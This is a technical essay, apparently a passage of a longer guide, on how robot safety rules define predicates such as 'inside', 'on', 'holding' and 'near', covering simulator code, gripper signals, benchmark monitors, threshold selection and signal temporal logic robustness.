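The right test depends on the hazard. A rigid plate whose centre of mass is over the shelf won't tip off when the robot lets go, so a centre test is a reasonable guard against dropping it. The same test is poor at preventing the cupboard door from closing on the plate, because the plate's edge can still stick out past the shelf.

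The centre test clearly fails with the utensils. The 18 cm utensil has its centre 9 cm above the floor of the mug, so the test classes it as inside. The 22 cm utensil has its centre at 11 cm, which is 1 cm above the rim, so the test classes it as not inside. Yet the mug holds both in the same way, and people would say that both are in the mug.

Leaning can also change the label. If the mug is 7 cm wide inside and the 22 cm utensil rests diagonally against the rim, its centre drops to about 9 cm and the label becomes "inside". The utensil's shape matters too. A 22 cm ladle standing upright on its heavy head may have its centre of mass below the rim but the centre of its box above it. *iGibson 2.0* then labels it inside, while OmniGibson does not.

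All four tests exclude the apple on top of the pile, though most people would say it is in the bowl. An annotator could extend the fillable volume upwards to include it, but then an apple that a gripper is holding above the bowl might also count.

People probably say that an apple is in a bowl because the bowl carries it. Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea when food moves from one container to another. They require the receiving container to support each piece, and each piece to be almost still relative to its support, moving at less than 5 cm per second and turning at less than 0.25 radians per second. Because the speed is relative, an apple in a basket counts as still while someone carries the basket across the room. The support condition is still needed, because a spoon lying beside a mug is as still relative to the mug as a spoon standing in it.

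### In the bowl, but not in the tray

If an apple is in a bowl and the bowl is in a tray, most people would conclude that the apple is in the tray. Logicians call a relation transitive if this inference always holds, but it does not always hold for tests based on centres.

Suppose a tray has sides 5 cm high and is open at one end. A bowl 24 cm wide and 8 cm high overhangs the open end, with its centre 2 cm inside the tray. The centre of the bowl's box is 4 cm above the tray's floor, so the bowl is inside the tray. An apple is inside the bowl, 5 cm from the bowl's centre on the overhanging side. The apple's centre is therefore 3 cm beyond the end of the tray, so it is not inside the tray.

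Enclosure does not have this problem, provided the software uses the same region for the bowl when it checks whether the apple is in the bowl and whether the bowl is in the tray. If every point of the apple is in the bowl's region and every point of that region is in the tray's, then every point of the apple is in the tray's region. The proper-part relations of RCC-8 are transitive for the same reason.

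This matters when one program produces labels and another reasons with them. Heintz and de Leng's system infers unmeasured relations by combining known ones. If an engineer fed it centre-based labels as though they meant "proper part", it could infer that the apple was in the tray when a direct test would show that it was not.

### On, leaning and supported

In *iGibson 2.0*, a cup is on top of a table if the two are in contact, a line straight down from the cup's centre of mass meets the table, and a line straight up does not. The third condition separates "on" from "inside", because a cup on a cupboard shelf has the cupboard both below and above it.

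Stanford's web documentation leaves the word "not" out of that condition, so as printed, the table has to be both below and above the cup. A cup on an ordinary table would fail this test, but a cup in a cupboard would pass.

Contact alone is not enough for "on", because a broom leaning against a table touches it too. Chiatti and colleagues divide contact into several cases:

- An object is *on top of* another if it touches it and is above it.
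- It *leans on* another if it touches it from the side and also touches something below, as a ladder touches both the wall and the floor.
- It is *affixed on* another if it touches it, is not above it and touches nothing else, like a clock on a wall.

They tried these definitions on 15 images from a robot that patrols an office looking for hazards, and compared the results with 268 relations they had labelled by hand. The software was right 94.6 per cent of the time when it reported "on top of", but only 66.7 per cent of the time when it reported "leans on", although it found 97 per cent of the true cases of leaning.

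Most of the false "leans on" reports occurred because the software, when separating objects in the image, assigned some surface points to the wrong object, which made objects appear to touch when they didn't. Boxes caused other errors. A desk's box includes the space between its legs, so the software missed that a computer under the desk was below it. For the same reason, the computer could count as completely contained in the desk.

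A contact test also gives an odd result for stacks. A cup on a coaster does not touch the table, so it is not on the table, although most people would say that it is. Huang and colleagues infer which object provides support in a fixed order:

1. Choose an object that the task names as a target, if the item touches it.
2. Otherwise, choose a target fixture that the item touches, if the item lies within its outline seen from above.
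3. Otherwise, choose the highest and nearest candidate within about 3 cm, as long as it is no more than 5 cm above the item.

This order handles clutter sensibly, but it makes support depend on the task. A cup that touches both a tray and a plate is supported by the tray if the task is to load the tray, and by the plate if the task is to set the plate. The last step does not require contact, so a cup hovering 2 cm above a shelf could count as supported. The check for whether a released object has settled compensates for this by also requiring the object to be almost still and clear of the gripper.

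### One name, several definitions

*Object States*, the user guide for the OmniGibson simulator, describes "inside" as a test that casts rays along three axes and requires hits on at least two. This resembles the older test in *iGibson 2.0*, but OmniGibson's source code works differently. A reader relying on the guide would expect the eraser in the roll of tape to count as inside, but the code would return false unless an annotator had marked the hole as fillable.

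Other predicates changed as well. In *iGibson 2.0*, a cat sitting beneath a table is under it whether or not the two touch, but according to the OmniGibson guide, "under" requires contact. The guide also leaves out the condition that separates "on" from "inside", so a cup on a cupboard shelf is both on top of the cupboard and inside it.

In *BEHAVIOR in Habitat 2.0*, Liu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2022) moved 45 of the 100 household activities in BEHAVIOR to Habitat 2.0, a faster simulator. The activities are defined with predicates such as Inside and OnTop. The researchers kept the definitions unchanged but had to write new code to check NextTo, Inside, OnFloor, OnTop, Touching and Under. The paper lists these six predicates without giving the geometry behind them.

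They present this portability as a strength, and it is one for describing tasks, because nobody has to rewrite "put the plate inside the cupboard" for each simulator. But a safety rule with the same text can forbid different things on different machines. They validated the new version by steering a robot through one activity, collecting misplaced items, in both simulators. A successful run shows that the predicates work in that scene, but it would not reveal whether the two simulators classify a half-inserted plate differently.

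## When does a robot count as holding something?

Software decides whether a robot is holding an object from indirect signs, such as how far the gripper's fingers have closed, what they touch, and whether the object moves with the hand. Each sign is misleading in some ordinary situations, so more careful definitions combine several.

Software can work out "near" and "inside" mostly from where things are, but "holding" depends on forces and on what would happen if the gripper moved. If a gripper holds a knife, the knife rises when the gripper rises and falls when the fingers open. Suppose a knife stands upright in a block with a fingertip on each side of its handle. The fingers may be squeezing hard enough to lift it or only touching it, and the positions in the two cases can differ by less than a millimetre.

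### What a gripper can report

The simplest signal is the last command sent to the gripper. If that command was to close, the software counts the robot as holding something. This is wrong if the fingers closed on nothing or the object has since slipped out.

The gap between the fingers is more informative. The Franka Hand, a two-finger gripper for a common research arm, uses it to check a grasp. The documentation from ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, gives the condition:

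> width − ε_inner < d < width + ε_outer

Here d is the distance between the fingers, and width is the value the programmer entered for the object. In Franka Robotics' *Gripper*, both tolerances default to 5 mm.

Suppose a knife has a handle 20 mm thick and a blade 2 mm thick. If the programmer enters 20 mm, the robot counts as holding the knife when the gap between its fingers is 15 to 25 mm. If the fingers close on the blade instead, the gap is 2 mm and the check fails, however firm the grip. Rule A would then let the robot carry the knife right up to someone. Entering 2 mm doesn't solve the problem, because the accepted range becomes −3 to 7 mm, so an empty, fully closed hand also passes.

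The Franka driver also provides a flag called is_grasped, which Franka Robotics' *franka::GripperState Struct Reference* lists next to the opening width. An engineer who uses this flag in a safety rule adopts the manufacturer's definition of holding.

Robotiq, another manufacturer, uses nearly the opposite test. Its grippers have no touch sensors, and they report an object when the fingers stop before reaching the requested position. If the robot commands the fingers to close halfway and the object exactly fills the remaining gap, the fingers reach their target and the gripper reports no object, although Franka's check would accept the same grip because the gap matches the expected width. Robotiq therefore advises programmers to request a position well past the point where the fingers should meet the object.

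A blocked finger shows only that something is in the way. Robotiq's *2F-85 & 2F-140* manual has a separate code for contact while the fingers are opening. That code is useful when a robot grips a jar from the inside, but a finger that opens against the side of a drawer would also produce it.

Robotiq warns that its detection function is unreliable for very small objects, and Intrinsic, a robotics software company, gives a similar warning about very thin ones. As a workaround, Intrinsic's documentation allows an object to be counted as detected if the fingers have reached the desired position. This would work for a sheet of card, but the fingers also reach that position when nothing is between them. This weakness matters for Rule A because a knife gripped by its blade is a very thin object.

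With some grippers, the user has to define holding. The gripper state in Flexiv's programming interface contains the opening width, the force and whether the fingers are moving, but no flag for holding. An engineer could define holding as "the fingers are still, apart and pressing on something". However, a force reading, or the motor current from which software can estimate force, doesn't identify what the fingers are pressing on, which could be a knife or the handle of a cupboard door. A high force threshold would also miss a gentle grip on a tomato.

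Touch sensors on the fingertips can show where the contact is, which helps to tell a squeeze from a bump. They can't show whether the object is free to move. For example, two fingers can press on both sides of a knife that is stuck in a chopping board.

### Holding in a simulator

A simulator keeps a list of which bodies touch, so software can identify the object a robot is touching without a camera. The software still needs a rule for which contacts count as holding.

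OmniGibson's *manipulation_robot*, the simulator's source code for robot arms, has three grasping modes. In "physical" mode, only friction and finger force keep an object in the hand. To check for a grasp, the software first uses the gripper's controller to determine whether the hand is grasping anything, then checks whether any finger touches the object in question. If the robot grips a spoon while the back of one finger rests against a knife, the check returns true for both. A comment in the code incorrectly describes this mode as ignoring which object the user asks about.

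The function can also return "unknown". Treating "unknown" as false would switch Rule A off when it may be needed, as can happen when the camera misses a person.

The other two modes attach the object to the hand. In "assisted" mode, this happens when at least two fingers touch an object that lies between them. In "sticky" mode, contact with one finger is enough. The software counts the object as held while the attachment lasts. Stanford's documentation for iGibson 2.0 likewise defines InHandOfAgent as true when assistive grasping is active on the object. NVIDIA's *Surface Gripper Extension* imitates a suction cup by creating a joint between the gripper and an object once they are close enough.

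Simulators take this shortcut partly because friction grasps are hard to simulate. In a forum post, *Stable grasping in Isaac Sim*, a user of NVIDIA's simulator reports that an object slips away when the gripper moves slightly faster, even with friction coefficients of 10, about 10 times that of rubber on dry concrete. The user's real gripper holds the object firmly.

With attachment, the predicate is exact because the software looks up a connection that the simulator created. But attachment hides the failures that a rule about dropping is meant to catch. A robot with a poor grip could satisfy Rule B in every simulated run and then drop jars in a real kitchen.

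### Grasp, slip, drop and release

Checking whether the object moves with the hand comes closer to the ordinary meaning of holding. But this check alone fails whenever the hand is still, because a knife lying on the table is also still and would count as held.

Huang and colleagues' definition of holding is probably the most detailed one published. They use separate predicates for contact and motion and evaluate both once per 50-millisecond frame.

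| Predicate | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Raw grasp | At least two finger bodies touch the object in the same frame, and the finger joints have closed past a set reading |
| Grasped | The same as raw grasp, but a change has to last five frames before it counts |
| In sync | Since the last frame, the object has shifted by less than 3 cm and turned by less than 0.3 radians (17 degrees) relative to the hand |
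| Dropped | "Grasped" has just ended, for whatever reason |
| Released | "Grasped" has just ended, and either the gripper is opening or something already supports the object |
| Left the gripper | The box around the object no longer overlaps the box around the gripper |

The threshold for the finger joints is 0.0399 in one simulator and 0.02 in the other. The two numbers are not comparable, because the first is a joint position in the gripper's own units and the second is a fraction of full closure. An engineer with a different gripper would have to find a new value.

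Raw grasp omits synchrony by design, probably because one of the benchmark's rules requires an object to stay in sync while the robot grasps it. If synchrony were part of the grasp predicate, an object would stop counting as grasped as soon as it slipped, and the rule could never detect the slip.

The software measures slip as follows:

1. When the grasp begins, it records the object's position and orientation relative to the hand.
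2. In the next frame, it predicts where the object would be if it had moved rigidly with the hand.
3. It compares the prediction with the object's actual position and orientation.
4. It replaces the old record with the new one and repeats the process.

Step 4 matters because objects often shift once as the fingers settle. Suppose a mug turns by 20 degrees in a single frame as the gripper tightens, then stays still in its grip. If the software kept the original record, the mug would count as out of sync for the rest of the journey, but making a new record in each frame limits this to one frame.

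This test does not detect slow sliding. At 20 frames per second, a limit of 3 cm per frame equals 0.6 metres per second, and 0.3 radians per frame is nearly one full turn per second. A knife sliding through the fingers at 10 cm per second moves only 5 mm per frame, so it can slip 20 cm in two seconds without exceeding the limit. Even an object in free fall passes the test in the first frame, when it falls 1.2 cm, and fails only in the second, when it falls another 3.7 cm.

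If there is no earlier record to compare with, the software applies the speed limits it uses for an object that is almost still relative to its support. These are 12 times stricter for sliding and 24 times stricter for turning, so the sliding knife would fail. An engineer could make the main test catch slow slides too by adding a limit on the total shift since the grip settled.

The name "dropped" is misleading, because the predicate marks every end of a grasp, even when the robot sets a cup down gently. "Released" marks only those that look intentional. An opening gripper is reasonable evidence of intent. Support from below is weaker evidence, partly because of the five-frame delay in "grasped". Suppose a jar slips out of a closed gripper 15 cm above the bottom of a bin. It lands after about 0.17 seconds, before the software registers that the grasp is over. When the software does register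 this, the bin is already supporting the jar, so the accident would probably count as a release. A monitor that used this delayed label would also miss the violation of Rule B.

Huang and colleagues test separation with boxes around the gripper and the object, because simulated contacts can vanish for a frame while the object is still between the fingers. Their monitor ignores a lost grasp if the two boxes keep overlapping until the grasp returns. But the box around an open gripper includes the empty space between its fingers, so a mug that the robot has put on a table doesn't count as having "left the gripper" until the hand pulls back, even if no finger is touching it.

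### Rules without a holding predicate

Peng and colleagues avoid the problem in their ManiGuard benchmark, whose released rules contain no predicate for holding. They use simpler conditions, including these:

- *Dropped*: the object's bounding box is below floor level plus a margin of 5 cm.
- *Upright*: the object tilts by no more than a set angle, which ranges from 15 degrees for containers of liquid to 45 degrees for objects on a cluttered table.
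- *On*: one object physically supports another.
- *Touching*: the robot is in contact with the object.

SafeManip and ManiGuard therefore use "dropped" for different events. If a robot gently places a cup on a shelf, the cup counts as dropped in SafeManip but not in ManiGuard. If the robot's elbow knocks a vase off a table, the vase counts as dropped only in ManiGuard, because SafeManip requires the robot to have grasped it first. A jar that falls from the gripper onto the table counts as dropped only in SafeManip, although ManiGuard may still report a violation if the jar tips over.

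To express "do not lift the jar until it is closed", ManiGuard requires the jar to stay on the table until it is closed. This covers every way of lifting the jar, including hooking it or scooping it up. It works because the jar starts on the table. In Rule A, replacing holding(knife) with "the knife is not on the table" would make the rule also apply when the knife is in a drawer or in a person's hand.

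ManiGuard also uses contact to decide when the robot becomes responsible for violations. It ignores any that occur before part of the arm has touched a relevant object, on the grounds that the initial scene caused them.

Peng and colleagues also ran tests on a physical Franka arm, but did not use the predicates there. Their monitor reads the simulator's internal state, which a real robot doesn't have, so a human operator scored the physical runs. They compared 12 combinations of robot policy, task and conditions, with 30 runs of each in simulation and 30 on the real arm. Success rates in the two settings were strongly correlated, at 0.91, but violation rates were almost uncorrelated, at 0.09.

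The monitor's and operator's violation counts sometimes differed widely. In one cluttered scene with altered colours or positions, the monitor found no violations in 30 simulated runs of the learned policy π0.5, while the operator counted 17 in 30 physical runs. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, so the difference could come from physics, judgement or both. An operator may well count an object as "dropped" when it lands on the table, but the software would not.

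### Four borderline cases

The table applies four of these tests to the knife in Rule A and compares each result with whether the knife would rise if the hand did. When closed fingertips pin or push the knife, both fingertips touch it.

| Situation | Fingers stopped short of their target | Two fingers touching, gripper closed | Moves with the hand | Robot touches it | Would rise with the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
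| Closed fingertips pin the knife flat against a table | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The knife hangs from one finger of an open gripper, by a loop on its handle | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The knife lies on a tray that the gripper holds | yes, because of the tray | no | yes | no | yes |
| Closed fingertips push the knife across a table | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The two-finger test is the raw grasp of Huang and colleagues, and its result differs from the last column in every row. This is a less serious flaw than it appears, because they designed the test for ordinary pick-and-place tasks, where fingers usually close around an object. Adding their synchrony test would not help with the pinned or pushed knife, because in both cases the knife moves or stays still with the hand.

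A robot could test whether it is holding a knife by raising its hand a centimetre and checking whether the knife follows. But a monitor only observes, so it can't make the robot lift its hand. Rule A also forbids lifting the knife when a person is nearby.

When two fingertips pin a knife flat against a table, the two-finger test causes a false alarm. The knife stays on the table when the hand rises, and it poses little threat while lying flat. Counting the knife as held is still defensible if the hand might start to drag it sideways.

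When a knife hangs by its loop from one finger of an open gripper, it can swing and is dangerous, but the two-finger test is false because only one finger touches the loop. If the robot instead puts both closed fingers through the loop, the test can become true, although the knife hangs just as loosely.

**On a tray or an open palm.** When a robot carries a knife on a tray, its fingers touch the tray but not the knife. An engineer can cover this case by defining "carrying" so that a robot carries an object if it holds the object or if the object rests on something the robot carries. Huang and colleagues do something similar for pouring by tracking the items that rest inside a container in the gripper. For a knife on an open palm, the definition also has to count the hand as a support. With this broader predicate, Rule A would stop a robot from bringing a tray of cutlery to people at a dinner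 table, which its owner may well want it to do.

Few people would say that a robot pushing a knife is holding it. But if the robot pushes the knife point-first towards someone sitting at the table, whoever wrote Rule A would surely want it to stop. The two-finger test happens to catch this push, but it would miss the same push made with one fingertip. For this hazard, "the robot is moving the knife" is a better predicate than any version of "holding".

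Rule B may need a different definition of "holding" from Rule A. Suppose a two-armed robot moves a jar from its right gripper to a tray in its left. If "holding" requires finger contact, the robot has released the jar outside the bin and violated Rule B, even though the jar is safe. If "holding" includes anything on the tray, the transfer is allowed, but a jar that slips out of the gripper and lands on the tray also counts as held.

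## Where do threshold values come from, and how are they tested?

Engineers take a threshold from a gap in measured data, a percentile, a physical or regulatory calculation, a trade-off between the drawbacks of setting it too high and too low, or their own judgement. They can test it by comparing the resulting labels with a person's, and by checking which labels change when they adjust the threshold.

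Huang and colleagues list 27 constants for their SafeManip benchmark and, unusually, acknowledge that data determined only a few of them.

### Gaps, percentiles and judgement

A threshold is easiest to choose when the data has a gap. A simulator's readings jitter, so an object can briefly seem to become stable or unstable when nothing has changed. In the recordings that Huang and colleagues measured, this noise lasted one or two frames of 50 milliseconds each, and every real period of stability lasted at least seven. They therefore require a change to last five frames before it counts. Any requirement from three to seven frames would have sorted their measurements the same way.

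However, a camera on a physical robot may produce longer bursts of noise, and they acknowledge that the time windows would need recalibrating on real hardware. They also use five frames to judge grasps and whether a microwave is empty, although they describe measuring only stability.

Contact durations had no such gap. The benchmark's rule against touching forbidden objects ignores brief grazes, but the durations tail off smoothly, so no number clearly separates a graze from a collision. Huang and colleagues used the 90th percentile, which was 20 frames or one second, and they call this a policy choice. A percentile describes how long contacts usually last, not how long they can last without doing harm. If the robots had been clumsier and stayed in contact longer, the 90th percentile would have been higher and the rule more lenient.

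They also give a released object 100 frames, or five seconds, to settle. They decided against a longer limit because 22 per cent of the slowest cases had not settled when the recording ended, so waiting longer would only have delayed the same result. But the other 78 per cent did eventually settle, and a long enough limit would have turned those violations into passes. The five-second limit is still defensible, since a cup that rocks for that long was probably not put down well, but this is a judgement that the data don't confirm.

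Most of the speed and distance thresholds, such as the 3 cm limit on slipping, come from judgement. Huang and colleagues matched them to the scale of the simulated robot and its physics, then watched recordings for obvious mistakes, such as counting a steadily carried object as colliding. This check can expose a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten, but it is unlikely to show whether 3 cm is better than 4 cm.

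### What does a missed danger cost?

Where safe and dangerous cases overlap, any threshold produces false alarms, misses or both, and someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the label with the lowest expected cost.

Let p be the probability that the current state leads to harm. Let c_false be the cost of treating a harmless state as dangerous, and c_miss the cost of treating a dangerous state as harmless. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × c_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

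> p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

which is the form that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) uses. If both mistakes cost the same, the robot should treat a state as dangerous when harm is more likely than not. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the limit is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

To set the threshold distance for near(knife, person), an engineer also has to know how the probability of harm depends on the gap between them. Suppose it is 5 per cent at 0.6 metres, 1 per cent at 0.9 metres and 0.2 per cent at 1.2 metres. With a cost ratio of 100, the threshold is about 0.9 metres. A wooden spoon would have a much lower cost ratio, and so a smaller threshold.

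This only works if the probabilities are calibrated, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. Of the states to which the software assigns a 1 per cent chance of harm, about one in a hundred must end in harm. A score that only ranks states by risk isn't enough. Calibration is difficult for rare events, because even 300 harmless approaches in a row only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of harm is below about 1 per cent. Engineers can't let a robot cut people to collect harmful cases, so they have to rely on dummies, simulations and near misses.

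The 2020 work also describes a more direct method, which is to try many thresholds on recorded cases, add up the penalties for each, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. An engineer can apply this to distances without estimating any probabilities. In the invented example below, the penalty for a miss is again 100 times the penalty for a false alarm.

| Threshold | Missed contacts | False alarms | Total cost |
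|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 3 | 20 | 320 |
| 0.8 m | 1 | 90 | 190 |
| 1.1 m | 0 | 260 | 260 |

If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, a threshold of 0.8 metres gives the lowest weighted total of errors, although the knife touches someone once. Anyone who finds that contact unacceptable must weight a miss more heavily, and 1.1 metres becomes the best threshold once a miss counts as much as more than 170 false alarms. The stopping-distance calculation assumes the worst case, so it doesn't require choosing a weight, but it produces more false alarms.

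### Fitting thresholds to recordings

Software can also work out a threshold from recordings of robots. The usual tool is parametric STL, a version of signal temporal logic in which some of the numbers are left blank. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) credits Asarin and colleagues with introducing it. For Rule A, an engineer could write this template:

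> always, while the robot holds the knife, gap(knife, person) ≥ d

The software then searches for a value of d that fits the recordings. The search is simple because the template is monotonic in d. *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) explains that raising a monotonic parameter can change the verdict in only one direction. Here, a larger d can turn a satisfied rule into a violated one but never the reverse, so the largest d for which a recording satisfies the rule is the smallest gap recorded while the robot holds the knife.

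If the smallest gap across 50 recordings is 0.42 metres, then d is 0.42 metres. This value depends on what the robots happened to do, so a single careless run would lower it and a spacious laboratory would raise it.

Recordings of unwanted behaviour help engineers choose a threshold. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) concerns formulas that software learns from recordings labelled as desired or undesired. Suppose the knife came within 0.30 metres of someone in every undesired run and never closer than 0.42 metres in a desired one. Any d above 0.30 and up to 0.42 separates the two groups. If the groups overlap, no value of d separates them, and the engineer again has to weigh misses against false alarms.

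*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) fits thresholds only to recordings of a robot succeeding at a task. A vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text, writes the STL templates from a video of the task, and the software fills in the numbers from the recordings. For an upper limit, such as how close counts as near, it uses a high percentile, for example the 95th, so that one odd moment doesn't determine the result. It fits the numbers on 70 per cent of the runs, tests each formula on the rest, and keeps the formulas that roughly nine in ten of the remaining runs satisfy.

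One task was to stand a peg on its end and let go. The fitted threshold counted the peg as upright at tilts of up to 15.9 degrees, but the peg tips over at 11.8 degrees. A robot trained with these formulas got the peg upright at some point in 59 per cent of attempts, but the peg was still upright at the end in only 5 per cent. Atasever and colleagues trace the failures to the loose threshold, because the robot often let go before the peg had settled.

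Testing on the remaining runs could not have caught this error, because those runs were also successful and a looser definition of upright only makes the formulas easier to satisfy. A simple calculation from the peg's height and width would have caught it. A uniform block tips over once it tilts far enough for its centre of mass to pass beyond its bottom edge, and the tangent of that angle is the block's width divided by its height. An angle of 11.8 degrees corresponds to a peg about 4.8 times as tall as it is wide.

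### SafeManip's tests

Huang and colleagues first ran their monitor on recordings of people operating the simulated robots by remote control. These demonstrations were all successful, so a monitor that often reported violations in them would probably be picking up noise. The table shows the percentage of rule checks that ended in a violation, for the demonstrations and for the learned policies that the benchmark evaluates.

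| Task collection | Human demonstrations | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 (kitchens) | 0.73% | 6.6% |
| LIBERO (mostly tabletops) | 0.10% | 0.8% |

They describe the difference as one to two orders of magnitude, but the ratios are about nine and eight. The difference is still good evidence that the monitor responds to something learned policies do more often than people. It doesn't show that the monitor catches most violations, because a monitor that missed nine out of ten could produce the same ratios.

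A human reviewer then checked all 81 violations the monitor reported in the demonstrations, along with 19 cases where it found the rule satisfied, and agreed with its verdict in all 100. This is strong evidence that the monitor raised few if any false alarms on the demonstrations, since the reviewer checked every reported violation. However, the review panel showed the monitor's verdict and a timeline for each predicate, which may have inclined the reviewer to agree.

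The audit provides much less evidence about missed violations. Even if the 19 satisfied cases were a random sample, finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15 per cent. At that rate, the monitor would have missed about 20 violations in the kitchen demonstrations for each one it reported. The true rate is probably far lower, but showing that would require checking a few hundred satisfied cases.

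Huang and colleagues varied seven thresholds one at a time, compared the new labels with the 100 audited cases, and counted how many of 6,680 verdicts changed. Six of the thresholds had no effect at any value they tried. For the seventh, the contact tolerance, agreement with the reviewer stayed at 100 per cent up to the chosen value of 20 frames, then fell to 75 per cent at 40 frames and beyond.

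They take this as a sign that 20 frames is well placed, at the edge of the range where the monitor and the reviewer agree. But the test partly guarantees this result, because the 81 audited violations are the ones the monitor reported with the tolerance at 20 frames. With a lower tolerance, the monitor would still report all of them, and with a higher one it could only miss some. If the default had been 40 frames, the audit would have contained only contacts longer than that, and the monitor and the reviewer would have agreed on every violation up to a tolerance of at least 40.

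The six flat results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Skilled robot operators grip things firmly and put them down gently, so their recordings probably contain few cases near a threshold. If no mug slips by more than a few millimetres per frame, limits of 2 cm and 4 cm give the same result. The choice of limit could matter a lot for a learned policy with a poor grip, and the benchmark exists to evaluate such policies.

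Varying one threshold at a time can also miss effects that depend on two. Suppose a rule requires that, when the time limit for settling expires, a bowl is moving at no more than 5 cm per second and the gripper is at least 1 cm from it. If the bowl is rocking at 6 cm per second and the gripper is 8 mm away, the rule is violated. Raising only the speed limit to 7 cm per second doesn't change that result because the gripper is still too close, and lowering only the required clearance to 5 mm doesn't change it because the bowl is still too fast. Making both changes turns the violation into a pass.

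### Eighty-three definitions for driving

Research on driving offers a better test for missed cases. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (Chouai, Okumus and Kugele, 2026) defines 83 predicates for describing traffic scenes and gives their thresholds. To test the more complex ones, such as whether one car overtakes or yields to another, the researchers selected pairs of road users without looking at the software's output. People then labelled each pair by hand. The selection included pairs for which the software had reported nothing, so the test could expose misses as well as false alarms.

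Reviewers checked 1,607 candidates from one collection of recorded traffic and 1,266 from another, and the average F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.93 respectively. F1 combines the share of the software's reports that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. But only nine of the 83 predicates were scored. The rest, including "near" and the predicate for collision risk, were tested with consistency checks and visual inspection.

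The thresholds for safe following distances and collision risk follow UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. At 50 km/h, for example, the regulation requires a gap of 1.5 seconds to the car in front, or about 21 metres. It also treats a collision risk as imminent if avoiding the collision would take braking of at least 5 metres per second squared.

Chouai and colleagues decide whether one road user "crosses in front of" another by extending a line ahead of each and checking whether the two lines meet. They tried lengths of 5, 10 and 15 metres on separate development scenarios, chose 10, and kept that value for the test. Tuning the threshold on the test cases would have made it look better than it is. But a value that suits description may not suit a warning. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop, so with a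 10-metre line the predicate would first become true too late for the car to stop in time. The framework has a separate predicate for collision risk, and a safety rule should use that one.

Chouai and colleagues count two road users as "near" when the gap between their outlines, seen from above, is more than 2 metres and at most 5, but they give no derivation for these numbers. At 2 metres or less, the pair is "very near" instead. A rule that only forbids driving fast "near" a pedestrian would therefore apply when the pedestrian is 3 metres away but not at 1 metre. The definitions are public, so anyone writing such a rule can check them first and include both predicates.

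### What to record with each threshold

The documentation of a threshold should state its unit, the points between which the software measures, the source of the number, and the range of values tested. The table does this for three thresholds. The last is the threshold for "near" in Rule A, for the fast robot whose stopping distance came to 1.05 metres.

| Threshold | Value and unit | Reference points | Source | Tested range |
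|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden contact, Huang and colleagues | More than 20 frames at 20 frames per second (1 s) | Robot or held object, and anything it may not touch | 90th percentile of measured contacts | Beyond 40 frames, on human demonstrations |
| Near, Chouai and colleagues | More than 2 m, up to 5 m | Outlines seen from above | None given | None given |
| near(knife, person) | Up to 1.05 m | Surface of the blade and nearest surface of the body | Stopping distance, with the robot at 1 m/s and the person at 1.6 m/s | None |

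Leaving out the unit can change a rule without anyone noticing. If an engineer copies "20 frames" to a robot that records 60 frames per second, the contact tolerance shrinks from one second to a third of a second. The 3 cm slip limit has the same problem, because it also applies per frame.

The recorded value also has to be the one the software uses. In the driving framework, the collision-risk predicate looks 2 seconds ahead by default, but the standard launch program sets this to 3 seconds. For a car and a cyclist approaching each other at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this increases the distance at which the predicate can become true from about 20 metres to about 30.

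## How large a safety margin does a predicate need, and on which side?

A safety margin has to be at least as large as the sum of the errors it should absorb. If a rule requires a predicate to be false, the engineer adds the margin by enlarging the set of states that count as true. If the rule requires the predicate to be true, the engineer shrinks that set instead. Rule A requires "near" to be false, so "near" has to cover more states, while Rule B requires "inside" to be true, so "inside" has to cover fewer.

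### The distance to a different verdict

Suppose that one robot carries a knife and never comes closer to anyone than 0.9 metres, while another comes as close as 0.51 metres. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, both satisfy Rule A, but a measurement error of 2 cm could be hiding a violation by the second robot. Robustness puts a number on this difference. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define it for a single predicate as the signed distance to the boundary of the truth set, positive inside the set and negative outside. For "near", this is the threshold minus the gap, as in SpaTiaL, so with a threshold of 0.5 metres and a gap of 0.62, near has a robustness of −0.12 metres. The robustness of a whole rule follows from a few operations:

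| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not P | The robustness of P with its sign reversed |
| P and Q | The smaller of the two values |
| P or Q | The larger of the two values |
| always P | The smallest value of P over time |
| eventually P | The largest value of P over time |
| P until Q | For each moment, the smaller of Q's value then and P's lowest value before then; the result is the largest of these |

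While the robot holds the knife, Rule A reduces to "always not near", and its robustness is the smallest gap minus 0.5 metres. If the gap is 0.90, 0.71, 0.62 and then 0.80 metres, the robustness is 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12 metres.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a disturbance smaller than the robustness cannot change the verdict. If every measured gap in this example were wrong by up to 11 cm, the robot would still have satisfied the rule. When the state shifts by less than the robustness, each signed distance changes by less than that amount, and so do the minimum and maximum of several such distances, so the final number cannot cross zero. If the robustness is exactly zero, it doesn't determine the verdict alone, because the verdict also depends on whether the boundary belongs to the truth set.

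The calculated number can understate how much error a behaviour tolerates. Suppose a robot must stay on either of two overlapping mats, one reaching from −1 to 2 metres and the other from −2 to 1. At position 0, the robot could drift almost 2 metres either way and still be on a mat. But each mat has an edge 1 metre away, so the calculation gives 1, which is too low but on the safe side. The number is exact for a satisfied rule that contains only "and", "always" and predicates with or without "not". Rule A has this form while the robot holds the knife.

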